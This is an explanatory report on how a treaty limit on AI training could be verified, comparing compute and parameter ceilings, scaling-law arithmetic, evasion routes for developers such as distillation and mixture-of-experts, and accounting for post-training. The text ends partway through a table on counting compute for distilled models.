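# Verifying a treaty limit on AI training: checking compute before and during training, or auditing model size afterwards

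## What would be limited, and when could it be checked?

Governments could agree by treaty to forbid the training of AI models above a certain size. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such agreements since 2023, mostly out of concern that AI far more capable than people could escape human control. The two main candidates for the quantity to limit are the computation used to train a model and the number of adjustable values in the finished model. The treaty would also need verification, because rival states would be unlikely to hold back from such a valuable technology because of a promise alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another.

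### The basic terms

Modern AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, a physicist's case against building superhuman general AI, puts their number in the billions or trillions. He describes training as a long series of small changes to the weights, made to improve the network's score on some task. For a language model, the main task is to predict the next token in a text. A token is roughly a word or part of one, and developers count their training data in tokens.

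Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns general abilities from an enormous body of text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever scores well. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

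All of these activities take computation, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model, while FLOP/s is the number of these operations that chips perform per second. Chips are usually compared with the H100, a data-centre processor that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its peak speed is about 990 trillion FLOP/s (990 TFLOP/s) at the 16-bit precision common in training. Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips as a number of H100-equivalents.

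### Two ways to calculate training compute

One calculation starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the network multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and for them the formula counts only that fraction. The formula suits pretraining best. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates much of the text it learns from, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, and a treaty would have to specify whether those operations count towards the limit.

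The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

One of the main treaty proposals sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens takes about that much compute (6 × 91 billion × 1.8 trillion ≈ 10^24). That is 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 to make the best use of a fixed pretraining compute budget. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s deliver about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s (1,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4) and would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 10,000 chips at the same utilisation, the run would take three days. At two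 bytes per parameter, the finished model is a file of about 180 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The formulas use different evidence, so an inspector can check one against the other. Suppose a developer declares the run just described, and its 1,000 chips then work for 58 days. Either the training compute was about double the declared amount, or the chips ran at half the expected utilisation, or they spent a month on something else. The developer could claim either of the two innocent explanations, and the comparison alone can't show which explanation is true. Small excesses would be even harder to detect. If utilisation could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 50%, the same honest run could take anywhere from 23 to 39 days.

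### Why limit compute and not capability?

The drafters are worried about what a model can do, and the number of arithmetic operations used to train it is at best a proxy for that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, its governance team acknowledge that ideally they would put thresholds on capabilities directly. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and by then a dangerous model might be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, so they are less likely to cross a compute limit by accident than a capability limit, and a treaty body can act before the model exists.

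The same team's full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives a second reason for stopping early. Once a model exists that could cause catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, and the team expects those controls to be more invasive.

All this assumes that training compute tracks capability at least roughly. MIRI thinks the correlation is reasonably good, particularly if a treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. But it acknowledges that good data and methods can make a smaller run produce the stronger model, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls every year. MIRI also admits that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an automated AI researcher. A compute limit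 can be enforced early, but the choice of number is partly a guess, so MIRI favors setting it low.

Timing does not favour limiting compute over limiting parameters, because a developer settles the number of parameters before training starts, just as it plans the compute. The choice has to depend on other criteria, such as how closely each measure follows capability and how easily a developer could get around a limit on it. Heim and Koessler (2024) weigh these criteria in their comparison of metrics.

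### Four combinations

Negotiators could decide which quantity to limit separately from when to check it. Discussions of treaty limits often combine the two decisions by comparing a compute limit, with inspectors watching the data centre, to a parameter limit, with auditors examining the model afterwards. An advance check takes place before or during training, while someone could still stop the run. An after-the-fact audit examines a finished model or the records of a finished run.

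| | Advance check | After-the-fact audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute limit** | The developer declares the planned run; inspectors monitor the chips as they work | Auditors go through the records of the run, or repeat parts of it, and compare the total with the declaration |
| **Parameter limit** | The developer declares the model's design; inspectors compare it with copies saved during training | Auditors count the parameters in the finished model |

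Proposals for advance checks on compute are the most developed. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval first and would be monitored during training, and the treaty's governing body could pause the work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter arrangement. A developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would verify the notification before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. The arrangement would cover only large training runs at first. It also depends on the supplier being honest, which is a strong assumption when the supplier and the developer are the same firm or answer to the same government.

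Compute can also be audited after training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, sorts the measures in eight proposals by what each is meant to catch. Monitoring chip activity is meant to catch forbidden work while it is under way. Auditing declared runs is meant to catch false declarations later, either through a cryptographic proof of which computation produced the model or by running the declared work again. By their count, five of the eight proposals include at least one of these audit methods, and four require an authority's approval before training. Three include both, with good reason, because approval does little if nobody finds out whether the approved run was the one that took place.

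Checking parameters in advance has attracted much less attention, though it is technically possible. The parameter count depends on how many layers the network has and how wide they are, so a developer planning the 91-billion-parameter model above could file that figure with the treaty body before training began. If the developer also filed the token count, the treaty body could use the first formula to calculate the planned compute. Parameters could also be checked during training. Training software periodically saves copies of the model in case of a crash, and an inspector with access to one could count its parameters while there was still time to halt the run. The inspector would need to be sure that the copy came from the run in question, a problem shared by any check on declared work.

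An auditor can measure a finished model's size in moments once they have the file, but by then the model exists and its owner may have copied it. This weakness comes from the timing of the check, so a compute limit would share it if the treaty body looked only at the records of finished runs.

### The ceilings in the main proposals

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set a numerical ceiling. These are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and the proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Aguirre. The first two columns of figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten's list. The other two are calculated with the formulas above, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation and 20 tokens per parameter.

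| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring from (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ceiling in 29 days | Model size at the ceiling (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1,000 | 91 billion |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none listed | 10,000 | 290 billion |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 1 million | 2.9 trillion |
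| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 1 million | 2.9 trillion |

None of the ceilings on the list is a number of parameters. The last column gives only a rough estimate of model size, since a developer can use more or fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, raising the compute ceiling a thousandfold raises the corresponding model size about 32-fold, because the training data grows along with the model.

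The gap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP is large enough to make these different kinds of treaty. Developers have already released models trained with more compute than the lowest ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their agreement would let people keep using such models and let developers post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP, but it would ban new training on that scale. MIRI estimates that a run at the 10^24 ceiling costs around a million dollars, so the rule would bind many companies and universities as well as the few leading laboratories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a higher ceiling would be easier to police, since 100,000 chips training a model with 10^26 FLOP are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips training one with 10^24, but they gave this little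 weight. Their monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to be high enough that hobbyists never cross it by mistake. The 1,000 H100s in the worked example would reach it in seven hours.

Some proposals add a limit on speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would prohibit more than 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre more than 10^20, which correspond to the peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A speed limit sets a minimum time for a violation. A cluster limited to 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, even if it always ran at that speed.

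Scher and colleagues would get a similar effect by banning any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That figure assumes the chips run at peak speed throughout; at 40% utilisation the run would take five years. The weak point, as MIRI says, is that inspectors probably could not reliably find a cluster this small.

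### Whether any such limit is in force

No binding international limit on training compute was publicly known in late November 2026. The nearest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, whose teams first met on the subject in September. Official statements from both capitals, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military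 decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has declared that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next round of talks was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. None of these accounts mentions a ceiling on compute or parameters.

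## Why is a parameter limit easier to get around than a compute limit?

A parameter limit restricts the size of a model but not how long the developer can train it. A small model trained on a lot of text can perform as well as a larger one trained on less. A developer held to fewer parameters can therefore recover most of the lost performance by paying for more data and chip time. A compute limit prevents this because the extra training counts toward it.

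### Trading parameters for data

The usual measure of performance in pretraining is the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 study produced the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that predicts the loss. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team went on to train. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart. They found that the original formula fitted the data badly, mainly because of rounding and because DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

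loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / parameters^0.3478 + 2085.43 / tokens^0.3658

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second is a penalty for too few parameters, and the third is a penalty for too few tokens. The penalties are added together, so a developer can offset an increase in one by reducing the other.

The 91-billion-parameter model in the worked example (10^24 FLOP, 1.83 trillion tokens) has a parameter penalty of 0.0744 and a data penalty of 0.0681, for a predicted loss of 1.9597. If a treaty allowed only 30 billion parameters, the parameter penalty would rise to 0.1094, and the developer would have to cut the data penalty to 0.0331 to reach the same loss. That would take 13.2 trillion tokens and about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 30 billion × 13.2 trillion), which is 2.4 times the original compute, so the 1,000 H100s would have to run for 69 days instead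 of 29.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, with the predicted loss held at 1.9597 throughout.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) | Days on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 29 |
| 45.5 billion | 4.8 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 38 |
| 30 billion | 13.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 69 |
| 20 billion | 88 trillion | 10.5 × 10^24 | 308 |
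| under 14 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |

Halving the model takes only a third more compute, but the extra compute needed rises quickly as the model shrinks further. Below about 14 billion parameters, the parameter penalty alone exceeds the original model's two penalties combined, so no amount of extra data can make up the difference. Data could run short before the model gets that small. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, cites estimates that language models will have used up all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if datasets keep growing at current rates. A developer who wanted 88 trillion tokens would probably have to reuse text or generate it with other models.

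A developer can recover much of the lost performance without using more compute than the original run. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the original 1.83 trillion tokens uses a third of the original compute and has a predicted loss of 1.9948. If the developer spends the rest of the 10^24 FLOP training it on more data, the predicted loss falls to 1.9720, which closes about two thirds of the gap. With this extra training, the formula predicts that cutting the model to a third of its size raises the loss about as much as cutting the compute by 37%.

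The effect is also large in the other direction. Suppose negotiators decide that 10^24 FLOP is the most they can safely allow, and write this into the treaty as the corresponding model size, 91 billion parameters. A developer could then use 10^25 FLOP to train a 91-billion-parameter model on 18.3 trillion tokens, reaching a predicted loss of 1.9209. A developer with no parameter limit would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same loss, so the treaty would in effect allow about six times as much training compute as the negotiators intended.

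Under a compute limit, a developer can gain very little by changing the split between parameters and training data. The split in the worked example is already close to the best one, and moving far from it in either direction increases the loss. Better training methods would still get more from the same compute, but they would help just as much under a parameter limit.

The factor of 2.4 is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. With DeepMind's original coefficients, matching the larger model takes about 1.0 times the original compute, so the substitution would need no extra compute. Besiroglu and colleagues give good reasons to distrust those coefficients, but their own have wide margins of error too. The example also extrapolates far beyond the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of up to about 16 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens, whereas the 30-billion-parameter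 model here is trained on 13.2 trillion, or 440 per parameter.

The Chinchilla approach is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), but it has trouble with very long training runs. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found its formula "not flexible enough" to describe small and larger models together once training went far beyond the usual ratios of data to parameters. In *Skaling* (2026), a newer formula had less than half the Chinchilla formula's error when both were extrapolated to larger datasets in one collection of training runs. The exchange rate between parameters and data could therefore be better or worse for the developer than 2.4.

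Even so, developers already make almost exactly this trade. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, released in 2024, on 13 trillion tokens, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). That is about 480 tokens per parameter and 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers have reasons to keep models small without a treaty. Small models are cheaper to run, and Google chose the sizes of the next generation to suit standard hardware, according to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Evading a parameter limit this way would therefore look like ordinary commercial practice.

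### Small models against larger, older ones

Developers have also learned to get more out of each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measured this with "capability density", the size a reference model would need to perform as well as a given model, divided by that model's actual size. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density, as measured on five benchmarks, doubled about every 3.3 months. At that pace, developers could match a 91-billion-parameter model with a 30-billion-parameter one in just over five months.

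The paper cautions that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference model. Density also doesn't account for training compute, so some of the trend may come from the substitution described above, with developers training small models for longer and longer. A parameter limit that restricts capabilities when governments sign the treaty could be too loose to do so a year later, whether developers used better methods or more data.

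Alibaba's newer models have also outscored larger predecessors on several benchmarks. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared the company's new 32-billion-parameter model with its previous 72-billion-parameter flagship, both before post-training, and the smaller model won on 10 of 15 benchmarks. In April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, whose predecessor, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, had nearly 15 times as many parameters. According to Alibaba's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*, the smaller model scored 77.2 against 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 59.3 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks.

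These are the developer's own results, they cover only coding, and a one-point lead means little. The size comparison is also misleading. Alibaba Cloud describes the older model as having 397 billion parameters, of which only 17 billion are active for any one token. The new model uses all of its 27 billion for every token, so it does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token. Under a limit on total parameters, the new model would count as about one fifteenth the size of the older one, even though it would have taken more compute to train, assuming both trained on the same number of tokens.

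### Which parameters would count?

The older Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In a "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. An MoE model replaces some of the network's layers with several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks only one or a few of them to process each token. According to *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), this lets developers build very large models without a proportional increase in cost.

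*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral. Each layer of the model has eight experts and uses two of them for each token, so only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active at a time. Those totals imply that one expert from every layer adds up to about 5.7 billion parameters, and that the parts of the network that every token uses add up to about 1.7 billion.

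Negotiators would have to choose whether to limit active or total parameters. If they limited active parameters, a developer could keep adding experts to a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model and the count would barely change. If they limited total parameters, the treaty would restrict MoE models most, even though their size overstates what they can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) objects to parameter counts because switching to an MoE design can change the number of parameters a great deal without necessarily making the model more capable or more dangerous.

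A limit on total parameters would also leave developers some room to gain from using mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 1.1 billion total parameters trained on equal amounts of compute. Those with two or four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one. An MoE model uses less compute per token, so it can be trained on more tokens with the same compute. The paper's rule of thumb is that a model with up to eight experts beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it is trained on *n* times as much data, where *n* is its number of experts. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about models the size a treaty would target.

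MoE also gives developers an advantage under a compute limit. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that adding experts always improved performance for a given compute budget, provided the developer adjusted the model size and the amount of data to match. At 10^22 FLOP, their formula recommends 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens for a dense model, and 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens for a model with 32 experts. MoE therefore weakens both kinds of limit, but it doesn't create any doubt about what a compute limit should count, because every operation a chip performs counts.

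The treaty would also need to define what counts as a single model. A developer could train several models that each fall under the ceiling, then write a separate program to send each question to the most suitable one. This would work a little like an MoE model, though the parts would have less in common. Auditors could count the parts together, but they would need a rule for when separate models become one, and developers would have an incentive to design systems that fall just outside it.

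### Making a finished model smaller

Developers can also train a model that exceeds the parameter limit and shrink it afterwards. Some methods reduce the parameter count, while others reduce only the file size.

| Technique | How it works | Parameter count | Storage size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Removes parameters that contribute little | Falls | Falls |
| Distillation | Trains a new, smaller model to imitate a larger one | Lower in the new model; the larger one is unchanged | Smaller for the new model |
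| Quantisation | Stores each parameter with fewer bits | Unchanged | Falls |

Pruning works because the parameters of a trained network don't all matter equally. The developer removes those that score lowest on some measure of importance, and often trains the network a little more to repair the damage. Heim and Koessler name pruning as another way to lower the parameter count without necessarily lowering capability. A treaty would have to specify whether parameters still count if the developer sets them to zero but leaves them in the file, because a simple count would include them even though they no longer do anything.

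In distillation, the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. Ordinary pretraining shows a model which token came next, while a teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, which gives the student more information per word of text. Google distilled the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 from the 27-billion-parameter one, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Google also used distillation to pretrain Gemma 3, whose 12-billion-parameter version was trained on 12 trillion tokens.

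Distillation and pruning are most useful for evading a parameter limit when the limit applies only to finished models. A developer could secretly train a 91-billion-parameter teacher, distil it into a 30-billion-parameter student, delete the teacher and hand over the student. An auditor would count 30 billion parameters and find no violation. The developer could also prune a large model, delete the original and hand over the pruned version. Neither technique reduces the compute already used to train the larger model, and both usually add more. However, a compute limit has to specify whether the teacher's training counts towards the student's total.

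Quantisation shrinks a model's file without reducing its number of parameters, so it doesn't evade a parameter limit, but it could fool an auditor who went by file size. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) noted that the standard version of the new Qwen model was a 55.6-gigabyte download, or about two bytes per parameter, while the quantised version he ran was 16.8 gigabytes, or about five bits per parameter. An auditor who assumed two bytes per parameter would conclude that the smaller file held only 8.4 billion parameters. The published description of an even more compressed copy, *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 3bit*, still lists 27 billion. A limit written in gigabytes would be easy to get around, so a treaty should limit the number of parameters and have auditors count them.

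*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions weight sharing alongside these three techniques. A network with shared weights uses the same parameters in several places, for example by passing a token through one set of layers four times. Each parameter counts once toward the model's size, but the compute per token is as high as it would be with four separate sets of layers. Multiplying parameters by tokens therefore underestimates the compute unless the inspector allows for the repetition.

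### How Heim and Koessler rate the two measures

Heim and Koessler compared eleven ways of deciding which AI models deserve a regulator's attention. They rated parameters and training compute as follows.

| | Number of parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Low to medium | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | High |
| Difficulty of circumvention | Medium | High |
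| Measurable before development and deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Externally verifiable | High | High |
| Correlation with cost | Medium to high | High |
| Frequency of updates required | Medium | Medium |

Compute does better than parameter count on three rows of the table. It tracks risk and cost somewhat more closely, and developers find it harder to get around. The two are level on the other four rows, which include ease of measurement, ease of verification by outsiders and how early the figure is available.

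Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given architecture and training method, a developer can't reduce compute without making the model less capable. They see little to gain from limiting parameters separately. If a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best proportions, the compute budget already determines the parameter count. But models like Gemma 2 already depart widely from those proportions, and a parameter limit would push developers further from them.

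The ratings are expert judgements, not experimental results. Heim and Koessler call the table a first-pass ranking and the comparison preliminary, and they say many of its points need empirical work. They also designed it for domestic regulation rather than a treaty. They wanted a first filter to help a regulator choose which models to examine more closely, and they advise against using compute alone to decide what a developer must do. A company that crosses such a threshold has to file reports and run tests, whereas a treaty might forbid the model altogether, which would give a developer much more reason to look for a way round the limit.

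The "High" rating for verifying compute relies largely on cloud companies, which can see how much computing power a customer uses without looking at the model. The rating applies to a treaty only if those companies are honest.

### The case for a parameter limit

A parameter count is exact, so two auditors who count the same file by the same rules will get the same number. They don't have to estimate utilisation or decide whether to include a failed first attempt at training. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute, by contrast, has no standard method of measurement. They would leave post-training out of the total, for instance, while the EU's AI Act counts it.

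Auditors can also count parameters without knowing anything about how the model was made. If a model turns up on a seized drive or leaks onto the internet, and its developer has kept no records, an auditor can still count its parameters but can't read from the file how many operations went into training it. Under the EU's law, compute creates the presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the number of parameters is only one of the other criteria that regulators can consider.

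The number of parameters also affects who can run a model, because the chips have to keep all of the parameters in memory, including those of the idle experts in an MoE model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 30-billion-parameter model fits on one H100, while the 91-billion-parameter model needs three H100s, before allowing for working memory. A model with 2.9 trillion parameters, the size corresponding to the highest ceiling among the treaty proposals, would need 73. Training compute is a much weaker guide to the hardware a model needs.

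Quantisation, however, reduces the memory a model needs without reducing its parameter count. At about five bits per parameter, the 91-billion-parameter model would take up 57 gigabytes and fit on a single H100. A parameter limit also gives developers a reason to pack as much capability as they can into small models, which are the easiest to copy, hide and run. The compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B would fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on a high-end gaming card. If the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands, a rule that pushes developers towards such models could do harm.

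The strongest technical argument for a parameter limit is that a model's size limits how many facts it can store. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, from the well known to the very obscure. Li argues that developers can compress a skill such as reasoning into fewer and fewer parameters, but an arbitrary fact, such as the year a particular club was founded, takes a certain number of bits to store. Earlier research found that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a 30-billion-parameter model could hold 7.5 to 15 gigabytes of facts, however long it trained.

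The results fit this account quite well. Across 93 open models of known size, the number of parameters explained 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though reasoning performance per parameter improved quickly over that period. For MoE models, total parameters predicted knowledge better than active ones, which suggests that a limit should apply to the total. Li, who works at an AI company, mainly wanted to estimate the sizes of secret models by asking them questions, but the estimates were off by up to a factor of three in either direction.

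If the finding holds up, a parameter limit would restrict how much a model can memorize, and better methods or longer training wouldn't weaken that restriction. This advantage over a compute limit may not matter much in practice. A model with access to a search engine or document library can look up what it hasn't stored. The people proposing treaties are also more worried about AI that can plan, do research and act on its own than about AI that remembers obscure facts, and those abilities are closer to the skills that Li found developers can compress.

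A treaty could set both limits. With ceilings of 10^24 FLOP and 30 billion parameters, the best dense model has a predicted loss of 1.9720, against 1.9597 with the compute ceiling alone, so the parameter limit would worsen performance fairly little. Anyone who found a model above the parameter ceiling would know that it broke the treaty without having to work out how its owner trained it. But the parameter limit would also ban some large MoE models that took relatively little compute to train. Inspectors also still couldn't tell from a file below the ceiling how much compute its owner had used to train the model.

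## What can a compute limit fail to capture?

A compute limit caps the compute used to train a model, but the same amount of compute produces a better model every year. The limit also needs rules for which compute counts toward each model. Developers now train models on text generated by other models and build new models from old ones, so a model's official total can be far below the compute that its abilities depend on.

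### Better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. MIRI cites Ho and colleagues (2024) for a fall by a factor of about 3 a year. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed halved every 8 months. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of just under 2 to just over 5 a year. Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated a factor of about 6 a year in 2025, and Aaron Scher of MIRI estimated 16 to 60 in a quick analysis that December.

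These figures measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text after pretraining. Scher looked at benchmark scores of models from 2023 to 2025, so his figures include gains from post-training. His figures also measure how much less compute later developers need to match a capability that another developer has already reached, which they may do by training on the earlier model's outputs. A developer trying to reach a new capability might not save as much compute.

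The table shows what each rate would mean for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 10^24 FLOP capability to cost 10^22 | Compute needed today to match a 10^24 FLOP run two years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 9 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 3.6 × 10^27 |

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a run below 10^22 FLOP needs neither approval nor monitoring. Once a capability that needed 10^24 FLOP at signing needs only a hundredth as much, anyone with 16 H100s could reproduce it in about 18 days at 40% utilisation without having to declare it. The last column matters because treaties take time to come into effect. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote the proposal, and after two years at the fastest rate, the lowest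 ceiling now proposed would be looser than the highest one is today.

All these rates come from a period when developers had more chips for experiments every year. A treaty would take away some of that compute, so progress would probably slow, though nobody knows by how much. A parameter limit loosens over time in the same way as a compute limit.

### Does post-training count?

Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pretraining compute. At the time, this left out very little. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Fine-tuning was also too common for regulators to track. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over a million models, more than 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama.

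Reasoning models have weakened this case. Developers use reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on three benchmarks of science and mathematics, a model without this ability would need 10 times as much training compute to do as well. The reinforcement learning can now also take a lot of compute. In July 2025 xAI said that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. If the two stages used equal amounts of compute, counting only pretraining would miss half the total.

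MIRI addresses this with a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, for old models as well as new ones. For the 91-billion-parameter model, the ceiling is equivalent to about three days on 1,000 H100s. If the developer generates text at two operations per parameter per token and then trains on all of it at six, the ceiling allows about 137 billion tokens. If inspectors count only the training, it allows 183 billion. The difference is much larger for a developer who generates ten attempts at each problem and trains only on the best one. That takes 26 operations per parameter for every token used in training (10 × 2 + 6), but inspectors who count only the training would count six.

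Even 10^23 FLOP could change a model considerably. It is about 2.5% of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, and a much smaller fraction of that used for the largest recent models. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a report from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that gives UL2R as an example. This fine-tuning method greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

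They propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either at once or over several rounds. Exempting smaller amounts would spare small companies and researchers, but it would also loosen the ceiling slightly, because a developer could pretrain a model with 10^24 FLOP and add almost 1.5 × 10^23 more without it counting.

The argument for 15% is weak. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the smallest amount of extra training that would produce a detectable improvement, which they took to be a 2% fall in the loss. They calculated that this would need 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). That calculation holds only if enough training could bring the loss down to zero, but the corrected Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.8172. By that formula, 14.4% more compute lowers the loss of the 10^24 FLOP model by only about 0.2%, and a 2% fall takes roughly six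 times the compute. The loss is also a poor measure of post-training, because developers use post-training to improve performance on particular tasks. A 15% rule may be a practical compromise, but it doesn't mark the point at which new capabilities appear.

The EU's AI Act is more specific than the American executive order of 2023 about which computation counts toward a model's total. The Act includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, if the purpose is to improve the model before deployment. A treaty that borrowed this wording would need to add training after deployment. The executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying whether fine-tuning counted. That order is no longer in force, as *Keep the Future Human* notes.

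Pistillo and Villalobos read California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as counting fine-tuning only if the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. On that reading, a developer could have pretrained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25, and stayed outside the law despite using 1.8 × 10^26 in total.

Developers also use post-training to make models refuse dangerous requests. If all compute counts toward the limit, a developer close to it would have a reason to skip this training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) argues that accounting rules should avoid discouraging this kind of work. But an exemption for safety training would need its own check, because the same methods can teach a model almost anything.

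### Models made from other models

A student model gains abilities from its teacher, so its own training compute can be a poor guide to what it can do. Suppose a developer has trained the 91-billion-parameter model with 10^24 FLOP, uses it to generate 1.83 trillion tokens, and then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on that text. The student's compute total depends on which computation the treaty's rule counts.

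| What the rule counts | Total for the student (FLOP) | Under a 10^24 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
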